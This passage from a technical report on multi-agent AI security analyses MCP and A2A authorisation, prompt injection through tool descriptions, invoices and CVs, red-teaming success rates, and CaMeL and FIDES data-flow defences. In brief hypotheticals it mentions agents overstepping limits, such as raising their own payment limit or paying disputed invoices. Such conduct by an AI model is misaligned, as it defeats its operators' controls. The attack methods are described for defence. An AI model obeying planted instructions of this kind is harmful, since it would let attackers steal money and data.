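A forwarded token would work only if the accounting service did not check the token's audience, and such a service would also accept tokens that the agent had sent to other servers. An attacker who took over a minor tool, such as a currency converter, could use the tokens sent to that tool to read the company's purchase orders. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that forwarding can bypass traffic limits, and that the accounting service's logs may attribute the server's requests to someone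 else, which can confuse investigators.

The ban restricts each token to its intended service, but it does not require the new token to identify the clerk. If a company wants the accounting service to identify whose authority the server is using, it has to arrange that itself, for example through token exchange.

A server with its own token can still become a confused deputy. Suppose the purchase-order server uses one fixed ID at the accounting service for all its clients. After the clerk approves access once, the accounting service records the approval in a cookie in the clerk's browser. An attacker registers a new client at the purchase-order server, with a return address the attacker controls, and sends the clerk a link. If the clerk clicks it, the accounting service finds the cookie and skips the consent page. The purchase-order server then sends an authorisation code to the attacker,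 who can exchange it for a token. To prevent this, MCP requires such servers to obtain separate consent for each client before contacting the outside service.

### Optional authorisation and local servers

All of these steps are optional. A server that answers anyone who contacts it still conforms to MCP, and even a web-based server that uses authorisation SHOULD, not MUST, follow the procedure above.

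Many servers run on the same computer as the host, which starts them and exchanges messages with them directly. Under the specification, these local servers should take credentials from their environment instead of using the web procedure. The server software itself is the greater danger because it runs with the same privileges as the client. If the clerk installed a malicious server, it could read any file that the clerk's AI application could read.

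A client that offers one-click installation must show the exact command it will run and get the user's approval. Running the server in a sandbox is recommended but not required. Most accounts clerks could not judge such a command, so the company would do better to let only its IT staff install servers.

### Tool descriptions

A model reads tool descriptions before choosing a tool, so an attacker can put instructions for the model in a description. For example, the description of a currency converter could include an instruction for the payments agent to send the converter the details of every payment.

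NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US government's guidance on the protocol, describes a demonstration of this attack. Researchers connected a malicious server to a client that also used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server displayed a harmless tool description when the user installed it, then switched after its second use to one that led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages.

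Reviewing a tool only at installation would miss an attack in which the server changes the tool's description later. MCP recommends that servers notify clients when their list of tools changes, but a malicious server can skip the notification. A company could keep a copy of each approved description and block the tool if its description changes.

Descriptions can also be false. Servers can attach four hints to a tool, indicating whether it only reads data, makes destructive changes, can safely be called repeatedly, or reaches outside systems. If a server provides no hints, clients are supposed to assume the riskier answer to all four. Model Context Protocol (2026), a blog post on these hints, acknowledges that an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. Clients therefore have to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

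The hints are more useful on a company's own servers. A policy engine could use them to stop an agent that has read private data from calling tools that reach outside systems. The post recommends network controls or sandboxing to guarantee that a tool cannot leak data.

### Policy on individual calls

*Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) says that a person SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) overview says that hosts "must" obtain consent before using any tool, but this "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives formal force only to words in capitals. A host that never asks the user to approve a payment can therefore still conform. The overview also says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

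The rules for servers are firmer. Servers MUST validate all tool inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. As with NIST's SI-10 control, though, a server could arguably meet the input validation requirement with a simple format check.

A gateway, a proxy between the clients and the servers, is the natural policy enforcement point for stricter rules. On each call, it could check whether the agent may use the requested tool with the given inputs.

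The July 2026 specification makes a gateway easier to build. Web requests now have to carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, where a gateway can read them without opening the message. A server can also have selected inputs copied into headers. The gateway could then see that the payments agent was trying to call "pay_supplier" for 900,000 cents. The amount has to be in cents because MCP doesn't allow decimal inputs in these headers. The specification also advises against copying sensitive values into headers, so the gateway might have to open the message to check an account number.

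The company would need to configure the bank server to accept connections only from the gateway. Otherwise, an agent could bypass the gateway and connect directly. A network gateway also can't inspect messages to a local server, because they never leave the computer. The NSA warns that security proxies designed for MCP are still limited and should be used with caution.

A central gateway can make authentication the default. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) examined Smithery, a hosting platform that puts all its hosted servers behind one authorisation server. None of those servers allowed access without authentication, while seven of the servers hosted elsewhere (35 per cent) did. The comparison is small, but it suggests that a platform's defaults can protect servers whose developers would not have added authentication themselves.

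### Authentication on deployed servers

Zhou and colleagues made a much larger measurement. They used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices, to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. They then sent each one an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one false positive.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
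|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company that had meant the server for internal use. The study covers only servers that the search engines could find, so it doesn't show how companies protect servers inside their own networks.

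The researchers also tested 119 of the OAuth servers for flaws and found at least one in each. On 114 of them, anyone could register a client with any return address. An attacker could register a client with their own address and send a victim a link. If the victim approved the request, the attacker would receive the authorisation code. On 81 servers, a client could leave out or weaken the PKCE protection.

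These 119 servers do not represent all OAuth servers and were probably less secure than average. The researchers chose only servers that advertised dynamic client registration, because they could test these without registering by hand, and had to exclude 316 with strict corporate access controls. Even so, the results are a good reason to avoid dynamic registration.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a smaller study, tested 414 public servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8 per cent lacked OAuth. Some of those servers may have used API keys, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is the about 70 per cent of servers that had either no authentication or fixed tokens or keys. The difference doesn't show that security got worse, because the two studies found servers in different ways.

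Padilla also found that 41.6 per cent of 464 confirmed servers disappeared within three days, and attributes this to developers deploying servers without a security review, though some may have been short-lived tests. Whatever the cause, a company that connects its agents to public servers can't assume that a server it has approved will still be there a few days later.

### The NSA's guidance on MCP

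The NSA published its guidance in May 2026 for organisations that use MCP in production. The agency criticises the protocol for leaving access control, token lifetimes and audit logs largely to implementers. Some of the criticism is out of date because the guidance is based on the November 2025 specification. For example, the NSA warned that attackers could hijack sessions, but the July version removed sessions from the protocol.

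Servers that need to remember something between calls now issue a reference, such as a batch number, which the agent sends back with its next call. Because an attacker could steal or guess that reference, MCP requires servers not to accept it as proof of identity. Servers that use authorisation must also verify every request.

Several of the NSA's recommendations go beyond zero trust's usual access checks:

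- Treat every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, and look for hidden instructions in it.
- Block or restrict the forwarding of inputs whose source is unclear or may be a user.
- Sign sensitive messages and give them an expiry time, so that recipients can detect changes and replays.
- Log every tool call with its exact inputs and the identities involved.
- Scan the network regularly for MCP servers that nobody approved.

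The second recommendation could stop the fraudulent payment only if the orchestrator knew where the account number came from, and an ordinary MCP tool call doesn't include that information.

### Agent2Agent and agent cards

Google introduced A2A in April 2025 to connect agents from different suppliers and organisations. *A2ABreak* (2026) describes how a client agent finds a remote agent, authenticates to it and gives it a task. The invoice company might use A2A to receive bills directly from the stationery supplier's billing agent.

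Each remote agent describes itself in an agent card, a structured document at a standard address on its server. The card lists the agent's identity, skills and address, and the ways a client can authenticate, such as OAuth or an API key. The agent's operator writes the card. According to *We Have All the Cards* (2026), A2A does not require authentication.

The operator can sign the card cryptographically. If the company already knows which key belongs to the stationery supplier, a valid signature proves that the supplier's key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the agent has the skills listed on the card, or that the description is safe for a model to read, because a dishonest supplier can sign a card that contains hidden instructions. The signature also covers only the card, so it provides no evidence about the bank account on a later invoice.

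*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that signing cards is also optional under A2A, and that clients should verify signatures when present. An attacker who could replace the supplier's card could therefore remove the signature, and a client that verified signatures only when present would accept the substitute. The company should refuse unsigned cards from any supplier whose agent can affect payments.

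Authentication in A2A covers one connection at a time. If the supplier's billing agent passes a query to a delivery firm's agent, the delivery firm can authenticate the billing agent but cannot use the protocol to verify that the invoice company made the original request. A2A does not define the legal relationship between the organisations, so the invoice company would need a contract that states who bears the loss if the supplier's agent sends a false account number.

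### The protocols and the zero trust tenets

The table compares both protocols with six of the seven tenets in SP 800-207. It leaves out tenet 5, which covers monitoring the condition of devices and software, because a message format can do little to support that monitoring.

| Zero trust tenet | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protect every resource | Permits it, but an open server conforms | Permits it, but an open agent conforms |
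| 2. Secure all communication | Requires HTTPS for authorisation servers; relies on encryption it cannot enforce for other messages | Uses HTTPS between agents |
| 3. Grant least privilege for each session | If authorisation is in use, requires servers to accept only tokens meant for them; recommends narrow scopes and short lifetimes | Leaves permissions to OAuth or another identity system |
| 4. Decide access by dynamic policy | Requires headers a gateway can read, but no policy | Leaves policy to the organisations |
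| 6. Authenticate and authorise before access | If authorisation is in use, requires a valid token with every request | Permits authentication by the methods on the card |
| 7. Collect information | Offers conventions for tracing requests; leaves audit logs to implementers | Records the state of each task |

MCP comes closer to zero trust if the company turns on authorisation. The MCP server must then validate the client's token on every request, a stricter requirement than in Chandramouli and Butcher's design for services, which authenticates them once per connection. A2A addresses a harder problem because it connects organisations that may share no identity system, and it leaves more decisions to them.

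A buyer should therefore ask for more than "MCP support" or "A2A support" in a contract. For the invoice system, the company could require authorisation on every server, tokens that expire within minutes, signed agent cards and a gateway that checks each payment. A supplier can meet all these conditions within the two protocols, and the company can test each one before it connects the bank.

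## Attacks through an authorised agent and controls on data flow

A gateway can only check a payment against the facts it receives, and an ordinary tool call does not include the origin of an account number. An attacker who works through an authorised agent exploits this gap. Researchers have tried to close it with information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and limits what it may influence.

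### OWASP's ten threats

The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* lists the most critical security risks of AI agents. The nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025) compiled it with more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners and released it on 9 December 2025.

The table defines each threat and rates how well identity and permission checks work against it. The ratings are illustrative and don't come from OWASP. "Prevent" means that well-built checks stop the attack, "limit" means that the attack still happens but does less damage, and "miss" means that the harmful action passes the checks. The definitions of the first threat and the last three draw on Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* and Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025).

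| Threat | What happens | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | Limit | The reading agent follows the hidden line but cannot call the bank |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Miss | The payments agent has permission to pay |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An attacker exploits credentials or permissions that an agent holds or has inherited | Prevent | Separate identities and narrow, short-lived tokens leave little to exploit |
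| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or agent is malicious or compromised | Limit | An approved list keeps out unknown tools, but an approved tool can change |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that an attacker supplied or influenced | Limit | The code can reach only what the agent can reach |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information stays in the agent's notes or reference material | Miss | The agent has permission to read its own notes |
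| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or intercepts messages between agents | Prevent | Authentication and encryption protect the messages |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One agent's error spreads through connected agents | Limit | Segmentation closes some routes, but false data travels along the permitted ones |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation leads a person to approve something harmful | Miss | The person has the authority to approve it |
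| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts against its purpose | Limit | The company can revoke the agent's credentials once it notices |

Rating the threats one at a time overstates how well the checks work, because real attacks combine several threats. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a chain in which goal hijack leads to tool misuse, then cascading failures, and finally people trusting the result too much. The invoice fraud likewise combines goal hijack, a cascading failure and tool misuse.

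Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) calls an identity layer the best way to stop goal hijacking and tool misuse. Auth0 sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. The invoice fraud is a counterexample because every agent in it is genuine.

OWASP recommends "least agency", which TechRepublic explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. This limits the decisions an agent can make, in addition to the limits that least privilege puts on its access. For example, the payments agent needs permission to pay, but not the freedom to choose the account. An auditor could apply the principle by listing the decisions a model makes and asking why each one needs a model.

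The Top 10 is a list of risks and mitigations, so it leaves the design to the company. OWASP (2026) has since announced an Agent Control Standard, along with a new list of risks for applications built on language models.

### How often injected instructions succeed

The protection a company needs beyond access checks depends partly on how often planted instructions work. Researchers often measure this with AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. The agent receives an ordinary task that requires it to read data containing a planted instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction.

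An agent can score well against existing attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three test environments.

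Repeated attempts also raised the attackers' average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57 per cent on one attempt to 80 per cent over 25. A model's output varies, so a criminal whose invoice fails the first time may succeed by sending it again.

Models have improved a great deal since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded overall, and the success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

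The competition gave attackers more information than they would usually have, including the earlier conversation and the exact action to aim for. But it allowed them only one turn with the agent, whereas a criminal can send a second email after seeing what the first one achieved. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks which worked on more robust models tended to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. A company that uses a less robust model to read its invoices to save money is therefore exposed to attacks written for more robust ones.

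Low success rates also offer limited protection against repeated attempts. At 0.5 per cent per attempt, an attacker who sent 200 doctored invoices would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), if the attempts were independent.

The results of Anthropic's own tests depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the Claude Opus 5 results from Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026).

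| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test from the security company Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
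| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agents, 129 scenarios | 0% |

No attack on the browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is an excellent result. By the rule applied to the payments agent's clean record, however, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 129, or about 2.3 per cent, assuming that future attacks resemble those in the test.

OpenAI's models have improved as well. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely worked when they came directly through chat, but worked more often through tools and outside content, such as a doctored invoice. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that newer model as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

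In the invoice company's risk register, a model that cut the success rate of doctored invoices from 5 to 2 per cent would reduce the expected loss from $15,000 a year to $6,000. Changing the model would bring a good return, but the remaining loss would still be four times the $1,500 expected with the verified supplier list.

### How CaMeL tracks the origin of data

Information-flow control starts from the assumption that planted text will sometimes deceive a model, and restricts what can happen next. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues applied it to agents in 2025 with CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. Their design builds on Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, which assigns planning to one model and the reading of untrusted text to another. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, explains the main parts:

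1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never receives the contents of the invoices.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted document, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return values, such as a supplier's name.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. It also tracks which values depend on which others.
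4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy and blocks any call that the policy forbids.

For the monthly payment run, the planning model might write a program like this:

```python
for invoice in read_invoices():
    details = extract(invoice, ["supplier", "amount", "account"])
    if matches_order(details.supplier, details.amount):
        pay(details.account, details.amount)
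```

The "extract" line sends the invoice to the quarantined model. Suppose this model follows the hidden line and returns the attacker's account number. The attacker cannot add a second payment or call another tool, because the planning model finished the program before the system opened any invoices. But the program is now about to pay the attacker's account.

The interpreter has recorded that the account number came from an outside email. Company policy allows payment to an account only if the number comes from the verified supplier list or a clerk has approved it, so the interpreter holds the payment and shows the number to a clerk.

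Splitting the work between two models would not have been enough to prevent the invoice fraud. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks on control flow, which change the steps an agent takes, from attacks on data flow, which change the values it uses in steps already planned. The fraud is an attack on data flow, so a company that installed CaMeL without writing a policy on payees would still lose the money.

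The policy also has to allow some outside data. The amount comes from the same email as the account number, so a total ban would block every payment. The company can accept the amount because it matches a purchase order. A program that looked up the account on the supplier list would still use a supplier's name from the invoice, so an attacker could influence which listed supplier was paid but could not introduce a new account.

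### CaMeL's results and costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while completing a comparable share of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on MultiAgentDojo, their version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. They made 949 attacks on each model in each configuration.

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL on each agent |
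|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

CaMeL made a large difference for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but almost none for GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak to break GPT-5.5. The argument for using CaMeL with such a model is that its protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

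On AssetOpsBench, a test of agents that manage industrial equipment, CaMeL's protection lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

Most failures occurred because the planning model has to write the whole program before the data is read. Suppose an invoice shows that the supplier split an order into two deliveries. An ordinary agent can look up the second delivery, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step.

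The planning model also has to know the format of each tool's results in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added this information to every tool description. They consider this a modest, one-time job. Calls to the quarantined model, however, take time and computing power every month.

The effort of writing policies is harder to estimate. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, partly because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. Their results therefore measure protection against changes to an agent's steps, but provide little evidence about protection against a false account number in a planned payment. The results also exclude any legitimate tasks that policies would have blocked.

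*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies another difficulty with CaMeL, whose restricted Python keeps features of the full language that make it hard to prove in advance how data will flow through a program. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the plan before it runs. The checks use temporal logic, a formal way to express rules about the order of events. Such a rule could require a purchase-order match before every payment.

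### FIDES

Microsoft's design, FIDES, lets an agent choose its next step after seeing the result of the last one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label can be a list of people who may read the data.

When the system combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label. A payment order that contains a trusted amount and an untrusted account number is untrusted as a whole. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

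FIDES stores an untrusted result in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name, so the model can pass the data to a tool without reading it. If the model opens the variable, the conversation becomes untrusted and the policy may block later actions. The policy can also set different rules for different parts of a tool call, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in the body.

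Many tasks require the planning model to use information from untrusted data. FIDES can have an isolated model answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, and labels the answer according to how much information that form can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice from a fixed list of 200 suppliers carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A policy might accept either as a basis for action because, unlike free text, neither can contain a new account number or a planted instruction.

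Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a much older model than today's best. They left restricted answers out of this test because few tasks needed them. The attack counts below exclude cases that the benchmark wrongly marked as successful.

| Agent | Successful attacks, all four environments | Banking tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policies | 152 | 98.8% |
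| Basic agent with policies | 0 | 37.5% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 65.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 52.5% |

The policies account for both zeros. FIDES recovers some of the work that the policies would otherwise block. With o1, a stronger model from OpenAI, it completed 16 per cent more tasks on average than the basic agent under the same policies. Its extra calls to the isolated model add delay and computation, and Costa and colleagues had not yet tried to make it efficient.

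The perfect security score depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so none of those attacks could arrive through a trusted field. A company doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. If it marked the "notes" field of its purchase orders as trusted and suppliers could write in that field, the policy would let their instructions through.

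The banking results are especially relevant to the invoice company because many of the tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example by scheduling a payment. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment whether or not the file is genuine. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended, but a company that couldn't pay genuine bills would soon turn the policy off. The verified supplier list solves most of the problem by providing a trusted source for the account number.

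### Labels that survive a handover

Protecting each agent separately leaves a gap between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, and the database contained a planted instruction. The orchestrator and the database agent treated the database text as untrusted, and the instruction did not change their programs.

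The orchestrator then included the summary in its request to the notification agent. Each agent trusts requests from its orchestrator as if they came from a user. The notification agent's planning model therefore treated the planted instruction as part of its task, and the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

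They also prove that, under mild assumptions about the requests agents can handle, any hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data. In any such hierarchy, some request will lead one agent to fetch that data and include it in its instructions to another.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into an instruction field and a data field. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instructions, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The data keeps its tags as it moves between agents.

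In the invoice system, the orchestrator's instruction would be to pay the supplier in the attached record. The account number would travel in the data field, still tagged as coming from an outside email, so the policy check before the bank payment could take its source into account.

Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack in MultiAgentDojo, including the few on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that had got past separate CaMeL agents. On AssetOpsBench, its task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower on average than that of separate CaMeL agents, and 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models. A company that already accepts CaMeL's drawbacks therefore has little reason to use separate CaMeL agents instead of Multi-CaMeL.

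Some of the remaining errors don't involve attackers. In several AssetOpsBench tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one. The parent agent's program had already been set, so it continued with the wrong data. An invoice system could similarly request November's invoices, receive October's and pay them again.

Multi-CaMeL applies only where each agent takes instructions from a single parent, so it doesn't cover agents that deal with one another as equals. For example, the invoice company could not make a supplier's agent preserve its tags. The interpreter can also miss indirect influence. A program might set "account changed" to "no" and switch it to "yes" only if the invoice mentions a new account. If the invoice doesn't mention one, the "no" may keep its trusted tag even though the invoice determined it.

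Researchers are extending information-flow control to other parts of an agent's environment. *CaMeLoT* works on the agent's plan, while *Flowsh* (2026) applies the idea to the command shell, which many agents use to run programs and handle files.

### Data-flow control and zero trust

Information-flow control has much in common with zero trust. The interpreter stands between the agent and the resource and checks each tool call as it happens, as an enforcement point does. In Rose and colleagues' account of zero trust, a dynamic policy can consider many attributes of a request, and the origin of its data could be one of them. Companies can already write such a rule under control AC-4.

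Zero trust and information-flow control differ mainly in what happens after access is granted. A zero trust system does not normally track data once a requester has it, while information-flow control has to track each value through every later model, agent and calculation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of a sandbox that allows an application to send email. An injected instruction can still make the application send sensitive data in a plausible message, but CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from.

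Information-flow control is also decades older than FIDES. Dorothy Denning published a lattice model of secure information flow in 1976, and the labels in FIDES follow the same kind of model.

It is more accurate to treat zero trust and data flow control as separate principles that can share an enforcement point. The distinction matters when a company buys software, because a product that implements zero trust may not track data at all. A policy engine can't determine where an account number came from if the agent that read the email dropped the source label. The company has to attach the label when the email arrives and make every component preserve it.

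Data labels, in turn, depend on access control. An attacker who could steal the payments agent's credentials and connect directly to the bank would be able to make a payment without going through the interpreter.

### Harm from trusted data

A trusted label records that data came from an approved source, but the data may still be wrong. If a fraudster persuades an employee to change a supplier's bank details, the new account number will enter the verified list with a trusted label. A clerk's careless approval has the same effect, because every later check will rely on it.

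Untrusted text can also cause harm without triggering a forbidden action. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could make the isolated model return an empty summary. In the invoice system, a planted line could make the reading agent report an invoice as a duplicate, and the program would then not pay the supplier. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the general problem "branch steering", because the attacker chooses between paths that the program already contains.

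Neither design checks whether the planning model has understood the request or is pursuing the intended goal. Costa and colleagues note that models misread users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted. Suppose the clerk asks the system to clear the invoice backlog, and the planning model writes a program that also pays disputed invoices. The request came from the clerk, the account numbers came from the verified list, and the suppliers are genuine, so a policy based only on the data's origin would allow every payment.

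The same applies to an agent that raises its own payment limit to finish a batch, since no outsider supplied any of the data it used.

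## The EU AI Act and European security standards for AI

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers harms such as the unfair ranking of job applicants, as well as attacks. Tracking the origin of data would not reveal that unfairness if a system used accurate information from trusted sources. The Act is also binding, unlike most of the guidance that standards bodies and cybersecurity agencies have written for agents. A company that breaches its main duties for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

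### Paying invoices and ranking job applicants

An AI system can be high-risk either because it is part of a regulated product, such as the safety controls of a lift, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the invoice system is probably not high-risk and most of the Act's duties would not apply to it.

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job. An orchestrator passes them to a reading agent, which extracts each applicant's qualifications and experience. A scoring agent grades the applicants against the job description, and the orchestrator sends a ranked list to a recruiter, who interviews the top ten. This system has almost the same structure as the invoice system and almost the same weakness, since an applicant can hide an instruction in a CV, as in David C's example. But Annex III includes systems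 that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so this system is high-risk.

The Act exempts some systems on the list, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics. An orchestrator that scores applicants on their experience and likely performance is profiling them, so it cannot be exempt.

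Classification therefore depends mainly on a system's purpose and little on its architecture or the money at stake. The invoice company could lose $900,000 on one bad batch without its system counting as high-risk. This makes sense in a law that protects health, safety and fundamental rights, but it leaves managers to decide how to protect the company's money.

The invoice system could still become high-risk if the company also used it to rate the creditworthiness of suppliers who are sole traders or to monitor the accounts clerks' performance. Annex III covers rating individuals' creditworthiness and monitoring employees' performance. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, which may make the boundary clearer.

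### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, gives the delay in preparing technical standards as one reason for the postponement. The table shows the dates that matter most for orchestrated systems.

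| Date | What applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | The firm that trained the model behind the agents |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including some on transparency | A chat agent has to make clear to suppliers that it is an AI system, unless that is obvious |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | The applicant-ranking system |
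| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | An orchestrator that controls a lift's safety functions |

The National Law Review notes that the Annex III duties had been due on 2 August 2026, so employers and their suppliers have 16 more months to comply. It warns them against treating the change as a general pause. Discrimination and data protection law already apply to recruitment, whether or not an employer uses AI.

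### Duties for a high-risk system

The Act divides most of the obligations between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who is responsible | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and test it against measures chosen in advance |
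| 12, record-keeping | Provider | Build the system so that it logs relevant events automatically |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | Achieve an appropriate level of all three |
| 25, supply chain | Provider and its suppliers | Agree in writing on the information and technical help that the provider needs |
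| 26, use | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs |

Article 9 covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A provider would struggle to argue that a hidden instruction in a CV was unforeseeable, because a national cybersecurity agency has published that example. The provider would also have to consider risks that involve no attacker, such as low scores for people who took time off to raise children.

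Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't specify a record of each handover between agents. A log containing only the final ranking would barely help explain why an applicant came 380th. The provider should also record what the reading agent extracted, which version of the model scored it, and any changes the orchestrator made. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so by the time an applicant complains after seven months, the employer may have deleted them.

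Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which contributes to the approval fatigue that NIST warned about. A recruiter who opens only the top ten applications in the ranked list also can't correct a mistake among the other 390. The provider could have the system also select a random sample of low-ranked applicants for review. Article 14 requires a stop button where appropriate, but it is of little use once the system has sent the rejection emails.

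Article 15 of the AI Act requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, output or performance. This fits prompt injection better than the definition of security in NIST's AI RMF, because a job applicant, for example, has permission to upload a CV but not to change the ranking. The article also requires measures, "where appropriate", against inputs designed to make a model err, data poisoning, model poisoning, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, though it doesn't name prompt injection.

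### Duties for the most capable models

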